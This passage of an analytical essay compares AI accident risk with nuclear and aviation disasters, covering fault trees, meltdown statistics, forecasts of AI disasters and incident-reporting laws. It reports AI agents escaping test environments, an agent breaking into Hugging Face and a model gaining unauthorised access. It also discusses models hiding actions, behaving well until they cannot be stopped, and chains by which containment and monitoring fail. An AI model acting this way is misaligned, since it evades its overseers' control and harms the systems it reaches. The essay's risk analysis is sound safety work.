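After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers could explain why the control rods had raised the reactor's power, and they modified the other reactors of that type. An AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers can only partly explain how those numbers produce its behaviour. OpenAI's investigators had no faulty part to replace, though they could read what the agents had written and examine how the company had trained them.

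Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is less novel than it looks. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and incentives around the software, and point out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They give the example of a medical program that chose which American patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to measure how sick people were. Because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed this. Outside researchers found it by comparing the program's scores with patients' health records, without having to explain its inner workings.

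Software that people can read line by line has also caused deaths. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors. Kroll and colleagues blame overconfidence in the design, which led operators and regulators to discount the early reports.

This reply works well for hazards that someone has thought of. The researchers who examined the medical program knew to check whether equally sick patients got equal scores. Engineers can also use physics to rule out some kinds of reactor accident. The fuel in a commercial power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, however badly the operators handle it, because it contains too little uranium-235. No one can yet guarantee in a comparable way that a capable AI model will never do certain things.

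### Barriers that an agent can work around

Engineers can calculate in advance how hard steam will press on a containment building, but an AI agent that fails to get past one barrier may try another way. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 2,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of getting through.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped closed test environments before, and that the company tries to fix each weakness but cannot anticipate everything a creative AI might do. Booth also reports that Anthropic realised a model inside the company had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

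The calculation requires only that an agent keeps trying, which OpenAI's agents did. It does not depend on what, if anything, the agent wants, so it is unaffected by some critics' objection to describing agents as though they had intentions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

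Security against people is a better guide here than reactor engineering. Banks have long employed people who might steal, so they limit what each employee can access, record what everyone does and require a second signature for large payments. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that similar methods, which they call AI control, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had used them. They don't think these methods will be enough for more capable agents without much more research. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's escapes, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

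### A technology with a billion users

More than a billion people use AI, for tasks ranging from homework to drug design. Giving it up would mean replacing it in thousands of different tasks at once, whereas a country that closes its nuclear plants has to replace only the electricity they produced.

Like AI, nuclear technology has several uses, and governments have treated them separately. Italy and Germany closed their power reactors, but their hospitals went on treating cancer with radioactive materials. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour separate AI rules for each sector. But a hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same model. Unlike a reactor fault, which is no reason to doubt a cancer treatment, a serious fault in a widely used model is a reason to doubt it everywhere. After a large accident, a government might have to choose between leaving a suspect model running and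 switching it off in hospitals that depend on it.

### Where AI is easier to manage

Developers can withdraw or correct software much faster than manufacturers can repair machines. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. However, withdrawing software does not always undo the damage. Many of the computers that crashed could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. A company also cannot withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded.

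AI tests are easier to repeat than industrial ones. Engineers can't melt down a commercial reactor 3,000 times, but an AI company can run an agent through the same task 3,000 times. If the agent never misbehaves, and real tasks resemble the test, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks. Real tasks may also differ from the test in ways that matter. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing cited a system's good performance in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently. Unlike industrial systems, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

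Most AI failures also leave no lasting damage like the contaminated land around Chernobyl, where about 2,600 square kilometres is still closed. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed worked as before once technicians had repaired them. The exceptions are serious, though, because nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread, or private data once it is public.

### Accidents that people must survive to learn from

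Kroll and colleagues repeat the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Airlines became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the problems the investigators found. Learning from accidents this way works only if the industry, and the society around it, survive the early ones. A bad enough AI accident might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

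How much this matters depends on how many small accidents come before a large one. If one AI accident in 100 is too bad to recover from, then on average 99 survivable ones will precede it, which is plenty to learn from. If the proportion is one in two, on average only one will, and half the time none will. Nobody knows the proportion for AI, and it may rise as models become more capable and companies give them more to control.

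Apollo Research grades loss of control by how severe and how lasting it is, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". Companies can learn from deviations, and probably from bounded cases. They could learn from these milder cases how to prevent strict loss of control only if it has the same causes.

Kapoor and Narayanan find the events of 2026 reassuring on this point. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as support for their continuity hypothesis, and they expect the world to get some warning before dangerous capabilities arrive. They also note that the public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small.

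The evidence comes only from agents that someone caught. An agent that hid its actions well would not appear in it, and OpenAI found some of its own intrusions only months later, when it searched old records. So the incidents show that some failures come early and are easy to see, but not that all of them will be. Some researchers also fear that a more capable model might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, in which case the small accidents would give no warning of the large one.

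If people lose control of AI slowly, there may be no accident to investigate, because there would be no wreckage and no obvious date on which to begin an inquiry. *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies Nancy Leveson's safety approach to AI, describes loss of control as a process that unfolds, possibly as a vicious cycle, more than as a single decisive moment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* similarly warns that the most dangerous case is one in which people lose control too gradually to notice until it is too late.

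AI also changes faster than the industries it is compared with. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and tankers had changed very little by then. An AI law that took as long would apply to models several generations newer than the one that caused the accident.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can foresee every AI accident, and they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In practice this means better defences for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people actually use AI. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no bottleneck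 as tight, they argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. (Some of the researchers in Hatz's review would control the supply of advanced chips instead, though they concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that anyone can copy a finished model.)

Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is the internet. In its early years, teenagers could bring down large shopping sites, and worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report weaknesses, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster, and governments never had to restrict who could own a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, but it was survivable at every stage. Their critics doubt that this will be true of AI.

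*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection fairly well. Astronomers could wait for an answer because they had seven years' notice and knew which observations would settle the matter, whereas with AI the decisive observation might be the catastrophe itself.

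Narayanan and Kapoor also expected ordinary caution to stop dangerous systems early. They imagined a robot that steals paperclips after being told to fetch them as quickly as possible, and wrote that such behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". But in June 2026, OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the hacking test. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Narayanan's undated slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, had described the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

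Governments have not built much of this resilience either. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is because building it requires many agencies and legislators to co-operate over years, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The normal-technology view therefore combines a prediction with a recommendation, and the prediction seems less likely to come true if nobody follows the recommendation.

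Resilience cannot help after an accident that nobody survives, but it can keep some accidents from becoming that deadly. A month-long grid failure kills far fewer people if hospitals have fuel for their generators and water companies can run their pumps by hand. This is a good reason to build resilience even if Narayanan and Kapoor are much too optimistic, and they say that most of their proposals would help whichever side is right. The main dispute is over making powerful models widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would strengthen defenders, but they acknowledge the danger that, if they are wrong, it would release uncontrollable models that nobody could withdraw.

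### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lessons about organisations still apply despite all these differences, because companies rather than models ignored the warnings at Morton Thiokol, Babcock & Wilcox and OpenAI. Some works in Hatz's review recommend a rule from nuclear regulation that would counter the tendency to ignore warnings. Developers would have to show that their risks are below a limit set in advance, and nobody else would have to prove that a system was dangerous.

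Reporting may be even more useful for AI than for reactors, because the warning from Davis-Besse applied to a handful of similar plants, while a fault in one copy of a model is probably present in all of them. But a report helps other companies only if it is detailed enough to act on. Three days after OpenAI's admission, the policy researcher Helen Toner called for far more detail so that others could learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened*).

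The political lessons of industrial disasters also apply to AI accidents, because they concern voters, parliaments and organised groups, which will be much the same whatever causes the accident. These lessons need adjusting mainly because more people will depend on AI, and so have a reason to keep it, than ever depended on a particular reactor.

Physical containment is a poor model for AI, because no one can calculate the pressure exerted by an agent that searches for weaknesses. Accident rates do not carry over either. The record of American reactors since 1979 is good evidence of their safety because they are separate machines that change slowly. A million copies of a model running for a year without a disaster provide much less than a million years' worth of evidence, because one situation that none of them has encountered could make them all fail together.

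## How likely a large AI accident is

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full attempt to calculate the odds of a catastrophe that had not happened. American utilities were building dozens of large reactors, none of that size had melted down, and politicians wanted to know how likely a meltdown was. Anyone estimating the chance of a large AI accident also has no past example to work from, and has less data than the engineers of 1975, who knew roughly how often pumps and valves fail.

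### Odds for a meltdown that nobody had seen

Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a reactor accident had gone badly. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. It polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). When the Commission updated the study in 1965, a contractor calculated the chance as between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The Commission recognised that these numbers were absurdly low and shelved the update, which also predicted worse damage than the original (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*).

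In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator critical of nuclear power, asked to see the shelved update. The Commission refused but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people who worked on it for three years. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a rare accident by combining the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Their main tool was the fault tree, a diagram of those failures. Engineers had recently used fault trees in developing the Minuteman missile.

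A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Take a simplified plant that needs electricity to cool its core and has two diesel generators in case the outside supply fails. The core melts only if the outside supply and both generators fail together. Suppose the supply fails once in ten years on average. Each generator has a 1.5% chance of not starting and a 0.5% chance of being out of service for repairs, so it is unavailable about 2% of the time. Where any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds their chances (a good approximation when they are small). Where all of them have to happen, the analyst multiplies:

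0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004, or one meltdown in 25,000 years.

The multiplication is correct only if the generators fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance that both fail is then 0.2% from the shared cause, plus 1.8% × 1.8%, or about 0.03%, from separate ones. That is nearly six times higher than before. A third generator barely helps, because the shared cause stops that one too:

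| | Unrelated failures | One failure in ten has a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 1 in 25,000 a year | 1 in 4,300 a year |
| Three generators | 1 in 1.25 million a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |

Raju (2014) gives the example of Fukushima Daiichi in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be roughly one in 100 billion.

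Rasmussen's team knew about shared causes and wrote an appendix on them. They concluded that each year a typical American reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of melting down, which meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country with 100 reactors running. This was higher than most engineers had expected, but they also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than people feared.

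The summary presented this too confidently. The Commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which anyone can work out exactly, the study's numbers rested on limited data from two reactors. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method in 1978 but found that the team had understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary.

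The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as important routes to a meltdown, and had predicted that the containment building would hold. But it did not include a case in which operators misread a gauge and turned off the pumps they needed. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident rescued the method, because official inquiries then called for more of it. That seems fair, since the fault trees were good at showing where the plant was weak, which is useful even when nobody trusts the final risk estimate.

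Analysts can also use fault trees to grade near misses. In an example from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, inspectors discover that a pump has been broken for six months, so analysts set its chance of failure to 100% and recalculate. If one of the two generators in the simplified plant had been broken, the chance of a meltdown would have been one in 500 a year instead of one in 25,000, although nothing had visibly gone wrong.

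### Counting the meltdowns

The world's reactors have now run long enough for statisticians to compare such calculations with experience, which they measure in reactor-years. Ten reactors running for two years make 20 reactor-years. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted four meltdowns at power reactors up to the end of 2011, and Raju counted eight up to the end of 2012. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, lists three significant accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

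| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 or lower |

The studies of nuclear accidents all count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, but they differ on which others to include. Raju adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, in which part of the fuel melted. Rose and Sweeting leave those out but include one in Scotland in 1967. Both counts exclude experimental reactors. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* starts from ten core melts, including some at experimental reactors. It warns that the resulting rate of one in 1,900 overstates today's risk, because most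 of the melts happened in the industry's early years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks events by their cost in dollars, which gives it more than three times as many to study as researchers who use the official severity scale.

Fukushima can also be counted as either one accident or three. Rose and Sweeting count it once because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju counts each reactor, since each also contributes to the reactor-years. Both are reasonable, but counting it once is better for estimating how often there will be a nuclear disaster, and counting three is better for estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt down.

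Even the lowest of these rates is far above what manufacturers calculate for new designs. Raju cites rates of about one in 1.4 million per year for the French EPR, one in 2 million for the American AP1000, and one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. If every reactor in history had been as safe as those at Kudankulam are calculated to be, the chance of at least one meltdown by 2012 would have been about one in 650.

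Manufacturers can object, with some force, that old reactors are a poor guide to new ones, which have better safety systems. Raju allowed for large improvements over time and still could not reconcile the record with the calculations. Still, the fairest test of the 1975 study is the record of the American reactors it covered. They had run for 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the chance of a meltdown is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time is 17%, so Three Mile Island does not refute the study. At the same rate, the chance of four meltdowns worldwide would be less than 1%, but one of the four was at Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never examined.

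Raju's doubts about the very small numbers are also convincing because analysts can overlook things. Suppose a manufacturer calculates a risk of one in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that its engineers have missed something that makes the true risk one in 10,000. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, ten times the calculated figure. Below a certain point, an estimate depends mostly on how likely the analysts are to have made a mistake. An AI company that announced a one in 10 million chance of disaster would have to show that it understood its models better than engineers understand reactors.

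### What a clean record can prove

The more times a technology could have caused an accident but didn't, the stronger the evidence that it is safe. If the chance of an accident in each trial is *p*, the chance of no accidents in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this falls to 5% once *n* × *p* reaches about 3. So after *n* trials without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the chance of an accident in each trial is below 3/*n*.

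The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger put an upper limit of about one in eight on the chance of disaster per flight. Such evidence builds up slowly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Demonstrating that from the operating record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, more than all the world's reactors have run.

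AI has hardly any record of this kind. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in the four years since then no AI accident has come close to Hinton's brownout. If each year counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 75% a year, but the rule is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact limit is 53%. Four years without a disaster therefore don't rule out a 50% chance of one each year.

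The rule also requires that conditions stay the same, but for AI they have changed. A chatbot in 2022 could not have broken into another company's servers, so the years when it didn't are no evidence about the agents of 2026. Counting conversations instead of years does not help much, because conversations with copies of one model are not independent trials.

A small annual chance also becomes a large one if people live with it for long enough. The chance of at least one accident in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ:

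| Chance each year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% |

The formula also works in reverse, which makes it possible to compare forecasts that cover different periods.

### Fault trees for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want AI developers to analyze risk the way nuclear engineers do. They object that current assessments test a few selected dangers and rarely try seriously to cover all the ways an AI system could lead to harm. Assessors can use their workbook to go through these and combine the results into a report card with absolute estimates of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also presents a way to estimate risk numerically, based partly on experts' estimates.

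The weak point is the probabilities that go into the calculation. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a certain type of valve has stuck, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and measurements on one model may not hold for the next. A simple chain for an escaped agent has four steps: it tries to leave its test environment, the containment fails, the monitoring misses it, and it reaches something critical such as a power company. If an expert guesses 10% for each step, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. If the right figure for each is 30%, the chance is about one in 120, so a threefold error at each step makes the final estimate 81 times too low.

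These steps also share a cause, the agent's capability, just as the failures at Fukushima shared the tsunami. A more capable agent is better at getting out, avoiding notice and breaking into the next system, so all the chances rise together. An assessor who estimates the chance of each step from the behaviour of older models and then multiplies the estimates will get an answer that is much too low. For the same reason, nobody can yet grade the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as engineers would grade a broken pump. It showed that containment and monitoring could fail together, but there is no agreed fault tree in which to enter that result.

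Some researchers have therefore tried to measure danger without calculating a probability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading models on several factors and multiplies the scores. The researchers tested the approach in simulations, including some of covert scheming and of models cooperating to subvert control. They found that the risk depended on a model's capability, on whether its goals differed from its operators', and on whether weak controls let it act on those goals. The combined score shows how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. It could help a company compare two models, but a score twice as high does not mean that an accident is twice as likely.

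*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company, without giving numerical estimates. It identifies hazardous scenarios that the industry's current frameworks do not address. If nuclear history is a guide, identifying such scenarios may be more useful for now than estimating probabilities, since the 1975 study's warning about small leaks held up better than its public assurances about the odds.

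*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to estimate how likely each of the most promising ways of controlling AI is to work. It also quotes the International AI Safety Report on the disagreement among experts at the time. Some thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within the next several years, and others thought it likely.

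### Forecasts of a large but survivable disaster

Without a usable calculation, the remaining option is to ask people. Several groups have done so, but for very different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and also surveys the general public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and even odds that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the chance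 of such an event by 2031, about 15% for the experts and 17% for the superforecasters.

The two thresholds in that definition differ greatly in scale. A single coach crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is roughly the damage from a major hurricane. The panel mostly expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, so it was considering misuse as well as accidents.

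Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record, has a question limited to malfunctions, which asks whether one will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. In January 2025, the combined forecast from 136 people was 80%, with a range from 67% to 85%, according to *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. It was still 80% in October, when the forecast for a larger malfunction, with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, was 40%. The latter had earlier been 25%, according to *Probability of AI caused disaster*, which also explains how narrow the questions are. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, and a disaster does not count if people caused it through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. Under that rule, even a catastrophic version of the July incident might not have counted, because OpenAI had left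 its tests unmonitored.

In October 2025, bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave similar odds for a similar event. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths alone would reach the threshold. Bettors put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030.

Two other groups asked about much greater harm. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths within ten years. Samotsvety (2024) published the individual answers, which were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and combined them into 9.7% using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high answers. A simple average would have been 17%. One member said they went back and forth between 0.2% and 20%.

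*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to catastrophe in the next five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a comparable loss of something like democracy. In each of three rounds, they could see others' answers and reasons and revise their own. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took sensible, affordable precautions. Without new precautions, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

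The eighteen risks in that last result overlap heavily, and one disaster could count under several headings. Treating them as independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but would repeat the mistake in the calculation for Fukushima's generators. Saeri and colleagues warn against doing this, and say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Each expert also rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may well choose a specialism because it worries them.

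The last column below converts the forecasts to a constant annual chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure is for its experts.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 23% |
| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, October 2025 | $1 billion, or 100 deaths | 71% by end of 2030 | 21% |
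| Metaculus, October 2025 | Malfunction: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 8% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities: 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 21.5% in five years | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | about 15% by 2031 | 3% |
| Samotsvety, October 2024 | Over 1 million deaths | 9.7% in ten years | 1% |

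Most, but not all, of the variation comes from the size of the event. The Metaculus event has higher thresholds for both deaths and damage than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and it excludes misuse. It should therefore be less likely, but its forecast is more than twice as high, so the two groups do disagree. The Metaculus figure came from only 41 people, who had chosen to answer a question about AI disasters, so the forecast from the Institute's panel is probably the better guide. The panel's members also disagree a lot with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from differences between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

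These figures are not forecasts of human extinction or an AI takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. Some panellists gave low numbers because, like Russell's unnamed executive, they expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

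### How good are the forecasters?

Forecasters have a poor record on AI, mostly because they have underestimated its progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' models did so in July 2025. Later that year, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, but mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems, about a year later, in November 2026.

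The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. When forecasters keep revising in one direction, an outsider can reasonably expect the next revision to go the same way.

But these were forecasts of what AI could do, and a disaster needs more than a capable model. Someone has to connect the model to something important, the safeguards have to fail, and the harm has to spread faster than people can contain it. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still be right about how slowly electricity companies adopt new software. Forecasters who expect trouble are also sometimes wrong, and an earlier Metaculus question about an AI disaster resolved "no".

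It will also take a long time to find out who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 3%. Ten years without a disaster would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the first forecaster was right, which is hardly any evidence. For now, the best estimate is probably somewhat higher than the panel's figures, because the panel tied the risk to the speed of progress and progress has been fast. The panel also answered in May and June, before the public knew that AI agents could break out and attack another company unprompted.

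### Is "low probability" still the right description?

Forecasters on two platforms thought an AI accident that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion was more likely than not by about 2030. That is plausible given how heavily the world uses AI, since a single plane crash or one day of heavy losses at a large bank would be enough.

The better forecasts imply about a 3% to 8% chance each year of an AI accident that costs $100 billion or more. That is low for a single year, but over ten years it adds up to an alarming 26% to 57%. The yearly risk is not far from that of a nuclear meltdown. At Rose and Sweeting's rate of one meltdown in 3,700 reactor-years, the world's 443 reactors have about a 12% chance of producing one each year, and governments routinely plan for that. An AI accident of this size is therefore still "low-probability, high-impact" in the strict sense, but the label is misleading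 if it suggests that people now in charge are unlikely to see one. It fits events that kill over a million people much better.

Hinton's expectation of an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027 implies a much higher probability than any of these forecasts. For the 13 or so months from December 2026 until then, the panel's rate gives a chance of about 4% and the higher Metaculus rate about 8%. If the July incident should triple the odds, which is a guess and perhaps too large an increase, the chances rise to about 10% and 22%. The Metaculus question closest to his scenario was whether a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. The forecast stood at 11% in October 2025, though his brownout could happen in other ways and in other countries.

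Hinton's "we'll see Chernobyl" sounds close to certain, but he gave no probability or calculation. He understands neural networks better than almost anyone, but when a disaster happens depends just as much on how power grids and banks are run. He has also been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, but five years later hospitals were short of radiologists. On the present evidence, the disaster he predicts will probably not happen by the end of 2027, but a 4% to 22% chance is far too high to ignore. If nothing happens by then, that will be only weak evidence that he was wrong about the danger.

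## Laws on reporting AI accidents and paying for them

Forecasters have to guess at the chance of a large AI accident partly because nobody has systematic records of small ones. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some accidents, but none of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Fines for failing to report also don't compensate the people who were harmed. Since 1957, the American nuclear industry has had a special system for compensating people harmed by accidents, and some researchers want to copy it for AI.

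### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots but had no way of warning other airlines' pilots, much as the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island.

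The FAA responded by asking pilots to report their near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes the names and publishes what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, though this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

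The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the US. Barkett and colleagues suggest it as a model for AI because it is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. It cannot fine anyone or write rules. Nobody may use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies and crews more willing to co-operate. It also investigates accidents during tests, such as the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's experimental spaceplane and the crash of Uber's experimental car in Tempe.

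Reports help prevent accidents only if someone studies them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records showing that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years, 85 of them extremely close. The FAA already had this data but had not acted on it.

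### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. Companies that follow the code are presumed to comply with the Act, according to Georgetown University's CSET.

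| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Which events | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days |
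| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must also report but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

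The two American laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

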